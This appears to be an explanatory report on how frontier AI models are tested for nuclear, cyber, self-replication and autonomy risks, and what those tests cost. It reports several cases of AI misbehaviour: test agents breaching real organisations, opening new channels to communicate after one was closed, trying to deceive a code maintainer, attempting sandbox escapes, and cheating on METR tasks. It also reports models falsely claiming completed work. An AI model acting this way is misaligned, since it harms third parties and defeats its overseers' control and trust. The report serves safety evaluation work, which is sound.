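CAISI's predecessor set up TRAINS in November 2024 to combine expertise spread across the government. Its first members included the Defense Department, the National Security Agency, the Department of Homeland Security, the National Institutes of Health, and the Department of Energy with ten of its national laboratories. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. They develop tests and carry out joint risk assessments and red teaming, and their remit includes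 nuclear and radiological security.

By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. NIST didn't say in its announcement how many dealt with nuclear weapons or took place in a classified setting. The administration's voluntary tests don't appear to cover nuclear weapons, since Rozen describes them as measuring hacking ability.

Relying on the government also exposes this work to political disputes. In February 2026, the Trump administration ordered all US agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Trump, orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*). An NNSA spokesperson told Salem (2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*) that the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's products, which left the future of the nuclear evaluations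 uncertain.

The order did not end all cooperation. By June, Anthropic had worked with US intelligence agencies on an exercise in which its Mythos model looked for weaknesses in secure government computer systems, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). That was a cyber exercise, so it doesn't show that the nuclear work continued. If a biology evaluator lost access to a model, the developer could hire another, but few organisations could replace the NNSA.

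### Materials, facilities and radiological weapons

Public nuclear evaluations are scarce partly because of secrecy and partly because advice alone helps an attacker less with a nuclear weapon than with a biological one. Organisms reproduce, and many ordinary laboratories have equipment for growing them, but a bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which takes large facilities to produce and which governments guard closely. Phillips drew a similar conclusion from his own bomb design, arguing that if a student could do the work on paper, the government had to put stronger safeguards on plutonium.

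Developers therefore have some reason to spend more of their testing time on biology. But a government that already has nuclear facilities faces different obstacles, and better advice on enrichment or design might save it time. Anthropic describes the NNSA's work as assessing the risk of nuclear proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries or groups. Evaluators would learn little about that risk from a trial with novices, and they could not let participants practise with weapons material.

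A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. An attacker needs no enrichment plant or working bomb design, and some hospitals and factories use strong radioactive sources. The harm would usually be far smaller than from a nuclear explosion. Even so, the Department of Energy's guide includes radiological weapons among the areas in which officials should watch for classified information.

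The published evidence is very uneven across the four types of weapon.

| Weapon | Main needs besides advice | Examples of published evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | Organisms, equipment and laboratory skill | Question sets, expert red teaming, a laboratory trial with novices |
| Chemical | Ingredients and a place to work unnoticed | The WMDP chemistry questions, automated red teaming, attack plans by non-experts |
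| Radiological | A strong radioactive source | Attack plans by non-experts |
| Nuclear | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and specialised facilities | Attack plans by non-experts, accuracy figures for Anthropic's filter |

Developers' reports often combine the four. Anthropic, for example, put them under a single heading when it explained its decision to release Claude Opus 4.6. Readers of a conclusion about "CBRN risks" should check which of the four the published tests cover.

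The attack plans come from the Amazon study by Gupta and colleagues, which found material uplift only in the radiological domain. Their method suggests one way to test without a classified answer key, because graders can compare plans written with and without a model without knowing exactly how well either would work. It is less reliable for nuclear weapons, because a grader without a clearance could miss a fatal error in one plan and rate the two equally.

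## Why do cyber evaluations need long runs, new targets and strong containment?

Software can score a cyber evaluation by checking whether the model broke into a test computer and retrieved what the testers hid there. This avoids the main problem with nuclear evaluations, which need a secret answer key. Testers also don't have to recruit novices or equip a laboratory. But a realistic attack takes a model many hours, and testers have to build new targets as models improve. After several incidents in the summer of 2026, they also had to spend more on keeping models away from real systems.

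### From single puzzles to whole networks

A capture-the-flag challenge is a short hacking puzzle in which the model has to exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 71 such puzzles that UK AISI uses. No model could complete its expert-level puzzles before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of its attempts at them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

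Even an expert-level puzzle tests one skill at a time. Someone attacking a company has to link dozens of steps across many machines, which AISI says takes human experts hours, days or weeks. The attacker also has to work out the next step, whereas a puzzle's author guarantees that a weakness exists and is within reach.

Small failure rates also add up over a long attack. If a model has a 95% chance of success at each of 32 steps, and the steps are independent, its chance of completing all of them is

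0.95³² ≈ 0.19.

If steps were independent, a model would need a 96.3% success rate per step to complete the whole attack 30% of the time, and 98.4% to complete it 60% of the time. That two-point improvement would barely show in puzzle scores, although it doubles the number of completed attacks. Real steps aren't independent, because a model can go back and try another route, or make an early mistake that spoils everything after it. This is a reason to test the whole sequence instead of multiplying puzzle scores.

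Testers use a cyber range, a simulated computer network where a model can attempt an attack of many steps. AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates a corporate network. The attack has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later checkpoint of the same model did better.

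| Model | Completed attempts | Average steps completed | 95% interval for the true completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 | 0% to 31% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | – | 7% to 65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 6 of 10 | – | 26% to 88% |

In the April test, the seven unsuccessful attempts must have stopped after about 18 steps on average, a little over halfway.

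AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", tests whether models can attack industrial equipment. The first Mythos Preview checkpoint got stuck among the network's ordinary office computers, so its failure to complete the range provided little evidence about whether it could attack industrial equipment. The later checkpoint completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

Less capable models show a wider gap between single tasks and whole attacks. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for cyber abilities, evaluated Beam for Reflection before the model's release. Beam reportedly solved 43% to 60% of the single tasks, depending on the category, but completed none of the end-to-end scenarios. Multiplying the single-task success rates predicts roughly this result. If a scenario required five such tasks in a row, Beam would complete 1.5% to 8% of attempts.

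In AISI's ranges "The Last Ones" and "Cooling Tower", the attacker starts with access to the network. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) describes an open set of ranges in which a model has to find a way in from outside, then explore the network and take over several machines. The models completed a fair share of the tasks, but they overlooked hidden entry points and set off decoys meant to catch intruders. Their results also varied between repeated runs of the same task, so a single run is a poor guide to what a model can do.

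AISI's ranges have no active defenders, and a model is not penalised for setting off a security alert. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone has given it access. AISI is now building ranges with monitoring and a simulated response to intrusions. These will be more realistic but harder to build, because both the network and its defences have to work.

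### What one attempt costs

AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at "The Last Ones". The limit covers everything the model reads and writes, according to McFadyen and colleagues. Most of the tokens are text the model reads, because it usually receives the record of the attack so far each time it decides on a command. Text it has already read then counts toward the limit again.

Suppose the record averages 80,000 tokens and the model writes 1,600 tokens each time. A budget of 100 million tokens then allows roughly 1,250 commands, with 98 million tokens of input and 2 million of output. At the prices assumed for the refusal check, $4 and $20 per million, an attempt that uses the whole budget costs

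98 × $4 + 2 × $20 = $432.

Many providers charge much less for text that the model has recently processed. If 95% of the input qualified for a 90% discount, the cost would fall to about $97. AISI gives no dollar figure, and a model with higher prices would cost proportionately more.

One attempt therefore costs about as much as one to six runs of the 5,000-prompt refusal check, but takes far longer. If each command takes 30 seconds, including network response time, 1,250 commands take more than ten hours. Testers can run several attempts at once only if the developer's traffic limits allow it. On the shared access point described earlier, where each tester could use 720 million tokens a day, ten full attempts would take about a day and a half.

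A lower token limit would save money but could make a capable model look weak. McFadyen and colleagues tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with far more tokens than testers usually allow. Performance on the cyber benchmarks improved substantially with more tokens, and newer models generally reached higher scores when given more. A test with a low limit can therefore miss much of the progress from one model to the next. Mythos Preview's results on "The Last Ones" were still improving when it reached 100 million tokens, so even that limit was too low to measure its full ability.

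The budget also needs to match that of the attacker in the threat model. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting results across a range of budgets to show what both a person with little money and a well-funded group could do. Many individuals could afford AISI's limit of $432 an attempt. At that price, the attacker in Magic's safety policy, who has $1 million of computing power, could pay for about 2,300 attempts.

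Puzzles can be expensive too. Running all 71 of AISI's puzzles five times, with 50 million tokens per attempt, could use 17.75 billion tokens. That would cost up to $77,000 without the discount, compared with $4,320 for ten attempts at the range. The actual bill would be lower, because an attempt ends when the model finds the flag. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, the same puzzles would cost at most about $3,800.

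### What ten attempts can show

Ten attempts leave a lot of uncertainty about how often a model would succeed. If it succeeds three times, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 7% to 65%. The chance of three or more successes is less than 2.5% if the true rate is below 7%, as is the chance of three or fewer if the rate is above 65%. Six successes give an interval from 26% to 88%, which overlaps most of the first one.

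The improvement between the two Mythos Preview checkpoints could therefore be partly luck. If the two were equally capable, they would differ by at least three successes in either direction in about 26% of such comparisons. The later checkpoint's success on "Cooling Tower" makes a real improvement more likely. But AISI would need about 42 attempts with each checkpoint, by the formula used for the human trials, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 30% to 60% on "The Last Ones" alone.

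Halving the margin of error takes four times as many attempts. The table assumes a true success rate of 50%, where the margin is widest.

| Attempts | Approximate margin of error | Tokens | Cost without discount | Cost with discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±31 points | 1 billion | $4,300 | $970 |
| 42 | ±15 points | 4.2 billion | $18,100 | $4,100 |
| 96 | ±10 points | 9.6 billion | $41,500 | $9,300 |
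| 384 | ±5 points | 38.4 billion | $166,000 | $37,200 |

A precise result costs much less at the range than in a trial with people. The laboratory trial cost about $12,400 per participant, nearly 30 times as much as one attempt at the range. Time could limit an outside tester more than money. On the shared access point, 96 attempts would take 13 days, which is longer than most testers have had with a new model.

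The number of attempts testers need depends on what they want to claim. One success is enough to prove that a model can complete the attack. An attacker doesn't need a reliable model, since one that succeeds 10% of the time has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. On a defended network, though, the failed attempts might alert someone before the attacker succeeds.

A claim that a model can't do something takes more attempts to support than a claim that it can. Claude Opus 4.6 failed all ten of its attempts, but its true success rate could still be as high as 31%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%, a tester needs 59 failures in a row, which would cost about $25,000 at the undiscounted price. Getting below 1% takes 299 failures and about $129,000. A developer needs this kind of evidence to justify releasing a model on the grounds that it falls short of a capability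 threshold.

Counting completed steps gives more information about each attempt than recording only whether it succeeded. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and Opus 4.6 averaged 16, a difference that pass/fail scoring would have missed if both had failed every time. But some steps are harder or more harmful than others, so a developer can't tell from an average how close a model is to finishing.

### Why targets wear out

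Testers also have to keep replacing their targets. AISI has six puzzles that it estimates would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 solved five every time under that limit, and the sixth every time without it. Without the token limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate how long a puzzle must be before the models begin to fail.

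AISI keeps the limit so that it can compare new models with old ones, and acknowledges that this understates what the new ones can do. The limit keeps the test useful for measuring trends for longer, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether a particular model is dangerous.

Longer puzzles would help, but someone has to establish how hard they are. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its puzzles and estimated the rest. It has only a few measured times for the six longest puzzles, and timing three experts on each of those would take at least 144 hours of work in total. The 20 hours for "The Last Ones" is also an estimate, and checking it with five experts would take about 100 hours in total.

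Commercial testers describe the same problem. David Slater, co-founder of the AI security company Armadin, said his company's AI agents, helped by extra training and human expertise, beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks (Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*). He said the benchmarks were "totally saturated" by the end of 2025. Armadin sells security testing, so it benefits when customers distrust public benchmarks, but AISI's results support Slater's point.

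A target can also stop being useful because its solution becomes public. Many older benchmarks use real software flaws that have since been fixed and described online. If a model's training data included the description, the model may reproduce the published solution instead of finding one itself. Amin Karbasi, an AI scientist at Cisco, told Axios that when every model scores 95% on a benchmark, companies may be training on it. Cisco built its own private benchmark because it had no better way to measure its security models.

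According to Axios, Irregular released a benchmark in June 2026 that tests whether models can achieve particular results, such as reaching a restricted network. Such a test resembles a real attack more closely than a staged puzzle does. Testers will still have to replace its targets once models reliably beat them.

Evaluators can get a realistic target with no published solution by using a zero-day, a software flaw that the maker doesn't know about. Chris Canal, head of the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that his company had been asked for a harder version of a popular benchmark that would require zero-days. A single zero-day can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and Canal said he would have to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments.

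At that price, 20 flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million. A cyber test without participants could therefore cost as much as the largest published test with participants, the laboratory trial with novices, which cost $1.9 million. With 20 targets, a score of 50% would have a margin of error of about 22 points. These totals are rough because prices vary widely with the software and Axios quotes no other evaluator.

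Testers who buy a flaw also have to decide whether to report it to the software's maker. If they do, the maker will fix it and probably publish a description, and the target will gradually become less useful for testing. If they keep it secret so that they can reuse it, everyone who runs the software stays exposed. Responsible testers would have to report it promptly, so they might get only a few months of use from a $100,000 target.

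Testers could avoid this by writing their own software and planting flaws in it. Doing so takes staff time but puts no outside users at risk. However, planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, or may resemble those in older puzzles.

One AI company dismissed Canal's concern, telling him that its model could find new flaws itself using the open internet. That would save the purchase price, but the model would be looking for flaws in software that people depend on.

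### When tests reached real systems

In 2026, models under test attacked real organisations in several incidents. In the first to become public, models in an OpenAI cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in the test took part, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). An agent is a model running with tools that let it act on a computer. OpenAI had intended to keep the agents apart, but they found a way to exchange messages. When OpenAI's researchers closed one channel, the agents reportedly found another (Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*).

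Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests with faulty settings, some as early as April (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). Meta also disclosed incidents with a coding model, according to Eastern Eye.

UK AISI's own incident came to light on 28 July. AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one, and had run seven models a total of 122 times. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), agents in ten of those runs took a total of 19 unrequested actions against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive the person responsible for approving it, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of harm as a result.

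Ten of the 122 runs (8%) were affected, but the rate varied widely between models. Nine of the ten were with Anthropic's Mythos 5, about a fifth of that model's 43 runs. The other was one of 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol, and the remaining five models had none.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access to download tools, so they had not escaped from their test environment. It had also switched off the developers' filters to measure the models' full ability. AISI had judged this risk acceptable with earlier models and did not review the decision soon enough as models improved. In some runs, an error in the instructions also made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules. But agents acted the same way in other runs where they had everything they needed.

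The incident also shows how a leak can make the results unreliable. One agent left public messages and material that later agents found and used. The intervals above assume that attempts are independent. If one attempt helps the next, ten attempts provide less information than ten independent ones would, and a high success rate may be partly due to what earlier runs left behind.

### What the incidents cost in time and staff

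AISI stopped the affected runs within an hour of the alert, but spent days finding out what had happened. Software scanned the records of all 122 runs, and specialists read them for anything the software had missed or got wrong.

Anthropic's review was much larger, reportedly covering about 141,000 runs. At ten minutes each, one person would need 23,500 hours, or about 13 years, so software has to do most of the reading. If it flagged 1% of the runs, a person could check those in about six weeks. Ten minutes is probably too short for a cyber run with more than a thousand commands, so the review could take several times as long.

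Anthropic also halted external cyber evaluations, as it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). A halt disrupts outside testers more than a slow review does, because they can't do any of the work while it lasts.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations until it had made three changes. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, reports that AISI had made the changes and could resume most of its evaluations that week. Several AISI teams worked on them with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK government's cyber defence body. If ten people had worked on the changes full-time since the alert, the total would be about 90 person-weeks, or nearly two years of work for one person.

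Models kept improving during the nine weeks between the alert and the announcement. Before the latest models broke the trend, AISI had estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, the length would have grown by about 37% in nine weeks. After a pause, testers therefore have to examine stronger models with older tests.

The first change is tighter control of internet access. AISI now requires teams to justify access, which was previously normal in cyber tests. Staff have to decide which outside services each test needs and block everything else. That adds work every time someone builds a new range, since a rule that blocks a necessary tool will make a capable model fail.

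The second is monitoring during each run. AISI's general security system detected the July incident only after the agent had been active for some time, because nobody had set up a system to watch the evaluation itself. In the example above, an attempt produces about 7 million tokens of new text, which a monitoring model could read for $28. Staff cost more, because a run can last ten hours or more and someone has to be available to decide whether an alert is serious and stop the run if necessary.

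AISI now designs evaluations on the assumption that a model may act beyond its instructions, so testers must limit in advance what it could do. They also check that the model can solve the task by the intended route. For a cyber range like "The Last Ones", a full manual check could take about 20 hours, and testers may have to repeat it whenever they alter the network.

### How well can a test environment hold a model?

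Controlling internet access helps only if the model can't get out by another route. Evaluators normally run agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment on a larger computer system. Slater told Axios that models in his company's tests tried to break out of their sandboxes and into the underlying cloud system, using access keys they could reach. AISI's agents did not try this in July.

AISI has spent part of 2026 testing its own defences. In March it introduced a benchmark that measures whether agents can break out of a common kind of sandbox. In April it described an experiment in which a sandboxed agent called OpenClaw identified AISI by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed part of AISI's recent research activity, even though AISI had taken steps to prevent this. In July its engineers used frontier models to look for faulty settings in its testing platform.

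Refusal checks don't need this containment work, because the model only writes replies and has no tools to act on them. The work also has to continue for as long as models improve, because a sandbox that held last year's model may not hold the next one. Small evaluators need much the same containment as large ones, since the danger depends on the model, not the tester's budget. If the cost drives small evaluators out of cyber testing, developers will have fewer outsiders to check their results.

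### How much internet access does a realistic test need?

The argument for open access is that attackers can download tools, look up documentation and research their targets. A model tested without these resources may fail for reasons that wouldn't stop a criminal, and its developer could then release a dangerous model with too few safeguards. AISI says open access and disabled filters had been common practice in frontier evaluations for this reason.

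But the people put at risk by a test on the live internet never agreed to it. In AISI's incident, whether the worst outcome happened depended on one person noticing that something was wrong. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow. A more capable model could do real damage in the same conditions, and the better a model is at hacking, the more its developer needs to test it.

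Most tests probably don't need live internet access. If models need the internet mainly to download tools, testers can give them a local copy of the tools and documentation. The model then has much of what an attacker would use but no route to an outside system. Maintaining the copy takes work, and testers have to guess what a model will need. When a model fails because something was missing, they may have to add it and repeat the run.

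A simulated internet can include the outsiders a model might attack, so evaluators can measure such attacks without putting anyone at risk. In September, AISI reported on simulations in which GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, attacked outside software suppliers without being asked, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. It completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The simulations let AISI safely measure the behaviour that had caused its July incident.

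Simulations have limits too. Staff have to create websites, accounts and simulated people that respond believably, and a model that recognises them as fake may behave differently. Simulations also can't reproduce everything a determined attacker might find online about a particular target. A model that fails in a closed environment might have done better with more resources, so testers should treat a failure there as weaker evidence than a success.

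Live access is still hard to justify for a model that has completed a cyber range in a closed environment, because testers already know it can carry out a long attack and opening the network would mostly add risk. The decision is harder when a model narrowly fails, but testers could use more tokens, better tools and further attempts to find out whether it was close to succeeding, without connecting it to anyone else's computer.

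## How is the ability to self-replicate tested, and why is it slow?

A model that can break into other people's computers might also use them to run copies of itself. Autonomous self-replication means an AI system creates working copies of itself on other machines and keeps them running without human help. In METR's description of the threat, the system would also manage its own deployment and earn the money to keep operating. Such a system could be hard to stop, because shutting down one copy would leave the others running.

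Few developers name this ability in their safety policies. Of the twelve policies that METR compared in December 2025, only Magic's lists autonomous replication as a threat model. Naver and xAI have a broader category, "loss of control", and Microsoft has "advanced autonomy".

### Testing the parts instead of the whole

The main public benchmark is *RepliBench*, which the UK's AISI released in April 2025. AISI started from a successful replication, worked out which abilities a model would need, and divided those into smaller abilities until it could write a test for each one. This produced 20 evaluations covering four main abilities. The paper gives the number of individual tasks as 65 in its text but 86 in one diagram caption.

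| Ability | Example of a task | Results in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining computing resources | Open an account with a simulated cloud provider | Strong on websites and payments, but every model failed the identity check |
| Obtaining a copy of the model | Get a model's weights out of a protected server | Weak against the more realistic defences |
| Setting the copy running | Start a copy elsewhere that can repeat the task | Weak |
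| Keeping it running | Maintain control of several machines | Weak |

AISI tested seven models. On 15 of the 20 evaluations, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. On the hardest versions, that number fell to 9.

The standard is lenient. If a model succeeds on a single attempt with probability p, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in ten is

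1 − (1 − p)¹⁰,

which reaches 50% when p is only 6.7%. A model with a 6.7% chance at each of four stages would complete all four in a row about once in 50,000 tries. If it could make ten attempts at each stage, its chance would be 0.5⁴, or about 6%. The difference depends on whether a failed attempt alerts someone, which a simulated service can't show.

Testers avoid trying the whole sequence on the open internet because the model would have to deceive real companies and occupy real machines, and nobody could be sure of deleting every copy. AISI used a sandbox and simulated the outside services where it could. That takes work, since even opening a cloud account required imitation email and text-message checks. An agent that can copy itself also needs containment at least as strong as the controls AISI introduced for its cyber tests in 2026.

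As with AISI's Cooling Tower range, testers also learn little from an end-to-end run that fails early, because a model that can't pass the identity check might be excellent at all the later steps.

If self-replication requires every ability on AISI's list, a model that lacks one probably can't replicate by itself. A developer can use that as evidence that the model is safe to release. But some models may not need every ability on the list. Nobody has to steal the weights of an open-weight model, and an agent that takes over other people's computers may not need to pay for any.

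Success on every part doesn't prove that a model could replicate itself, because in a real replication it would also have to link the stages without anyone noticing. AISI doesn't claim that a model with all the separate abilities could do this. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* also points out that a perfect score wouldn't mean a model would try to replicate without being told to.

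Staff also have to work out why a model failed. Some models reported completing a task when they had taken no action. Others noticed the environment was simulated and refused to continue, skipped steps that seemed unethical, or ended their runs early. Ten attempts at each of 65 tasks would produce 650 records per model. Reading them at ten minutes each would take one person about 108 hours.

AISI's full trends report tracks 11 of the 20 evaluations over time. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models had exceeded 60%. However, AISI considered the models unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions because the tasks are simplified.

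The models were also still better at obtaining money and computing power than at setting up copies and keeping them running. An average can hide such an imbalance. A model with success rates of 90%, 90%, 40% and 20% at the four stages averages 60%, but it would complete all four only 6% of the time, compared with 13% for a model with a 60% success rate at every stage.

### Complete replications in 2026

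Air, Volkov and colleagues have since tested the whole sequence on machines with security weaknesses, in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). They report that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts, GPT-5.4 in 33%, and the older Claude Opus 4 in 6%, while GPT-5 never succeeded.

Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 copied the weights of Qwen, a family of open-weight models, instead of their own. To copy itself, either model would first have to get its weights out of its developer's systems, which the experiment didn't test. The Qwen models didn't have to do this because their weights are public. A version with 27 billion parameters copied itself in 33% of attempts, and a larger one in 6% to 19%. A successful copy could then repeat the process on another machine.

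These rates don't tell us how far a model would spread on the internet. Suppose each copy makes k attempts before someone shuts it down, and each attempt succeeds with probability p. On average, the number of copies grows only if

k × p > 1.

With an 81% success rate, a copy would need two attempts to produce more than one new copy on average, and with a 6% rate it would need 17. Air and colleagues measured the success rate, but the number of attempts each copy can make depends on how many vulnerable machines it can find and how quickly their owners react.

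Anthropic got a less clear result with small models, according to *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, a Reuters story from October 2026 in The Straits Times. Models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could carry out the separate steps but struggled to complete the whole sequence. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it in simplified tests that left out some security steps. Anthropic warned that small models could replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate.

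The Qwen model that copied itself in a third of attempts also has fewer than 30 billion parameters, but it ran on a data-centre processor, whereas Anthropic was studying internet-connected household devices. A claim that models of a certain size can replicate therefore means little unless the testers describe the target machines and what they left out of the test.

The ability to self-replicate is also different from the inclination to do so, and *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) argues that a high success rate at replication is not the same as a high risk. The researchers gave agents based on more than 20 models realistic jobs in which copying might seem useful, then measured how often the agents replicated uncontrollably and how severe the problem was. They found that the risk was widespread. Such tests require a different kind of environment, which must imitate an ordinary workplace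 closely enough to give an agent a reason to copy itself.

### How METR measures general autonomy

A model replicating in the real world would have to work for a long time without help and deal with unexpected obstacles, so METR also uses a general measure of autonomy, the time horizon. METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and concluded that it was a low-risk improvement on GPT-5, including for what METR calls "rogue replication". The model's 50% time horizon was 2 hours and 42 minutes, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes. A model that fails half the time at tasks of that length would probably struggle to run a campaign lasting weeks.

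*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method. METR first estimates how long a skilled person needs for each task. It then runs the model on every task and fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the human time. The curve can be written as

p(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ˢ),

where t is the human time, h is the 50% time horizon and s sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and s is 1, the curve predicts 80% success on half-hour tasks and 20% on eight-hour tasks.

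Real results are less smooth. METR originally measured GPT-5's time horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third of them, failed on every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the model works. Agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. METR runs the agent six times on each task, and *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates that all the runs could finish in about a day. But the whole evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks because of repairs and manual checks like those for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

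The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They have clear instructions and software can score them, but replication could also involve raising money or avoiding detection. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that time horizons can differ by a large factor between fields, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. The software horizon may therefore overstate how well a model would do at replication. But a model that can keep trying may not need a 50% success rate to replicate.

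### Why long tasks cost so much

METR has to keep adding longer tasks as models improve. In January 2026, it expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). It had measured human times for only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. Only five tasks in the suite take people 16 hours or longer, and METR considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable with this suite.

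To measure how long a task takes a human, METR pays professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience to do it as quickly as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools as the model. METR then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does.

Suppose METR wanted 30 new tasks of 16 hours each, with three experts doing every task. The work would take

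30 × 3 × 16 = 1,440 hours,

or $144,000 at an assumed $100 an hour. That is before any failed attempts. If half of all attempts failed, and failures took as long as successes, METR would need 2,880 hours and $288,000 to get three successful times for each task. The sum also leaves out the work of writing the tasks and checking that they function.

Evaluators have already paid for work on this scale. CeSIA's *Limitations*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, cites an evaluation in which people spent more than 568 hours on seven AI research tasks. That is about 81 hours per task, or $8,100 at the same assumed rate.

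The cost rises as models become more capable. In METR's January data, time horizons had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, a suite of 16-hour tasks would have to be replaced a year later with tasks of about 110 hours to be equally demanding. Using three experts on each of 30 such tasks would take about 9,900 hours and cost nearly $1 million.

More money would do little to shorten the wait. An expert working 40 hours a week would need almost three weeks for a single 110-hour attempt. METR can hire more experts to work on different tasks at the same time, but it chooses tasks that people can't easily split into independent pieces. It would therefore need to start this work well before a developer offered it a new model.

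Longer tasks make the results more precise. The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate with the old suite to 2.3 times with the new one. But the new suite also changed the estimates for the same models. GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR attributes most of these changes to the different tasks and to chance variation between runs.

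Errors in the human times also affect the results. If two experts finish a task in 10 and 14 hours and two others give up after 20, the geometric mean of the successful times is about 12 hours. This probably understates the task's difficulty, because it leaves out the two experts who gave up.

The LessWrong forum post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the models' time horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 16-hour horizon could be 7 hours or 37. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. AI wrote nearly all the code, so the results need independent checking. If they hold up, METR's data are better for measuring how fast models improve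 than for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold set in hours.

### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

Scoring can affect a time horizon even more than the human completion times do. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting a fault in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. For example, in one task the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

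| How METR counted attempts to cheat | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and METR considered none of them robust. At one doubling every 131 days, models would need about 20 months to improve that much.

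Each way of scoring attempts to cheat has a problem. Counting them all as failures can understate a model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Excluding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

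Cheating has such a large effect partly because the suite has so few long tasks. Six attempts at each of the five longest tasks make only 30 runs. If a model succeeded honestly in 6 runs, cheated in 15 and failed the other 9, its success rate on those tasks would be 20% if cheating counted as failure, 40% if the runs with cheating were excluded, and 70% if cheating counted as success.

METR thinks the wording of tasks and prompts can also affect how often a model cheats. Testers could try clearer instructions, but they would have to repeat the runs and check them again.

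METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had provided. The conclusion may well be right, but it depended on OpenAI's own figures after METR's independent measurement had failed.

### Tasks that need human graders

METR revised its measurements again on 20 November 2026. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe capabilities relevant to AI R&D as "getting harder to measure" in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

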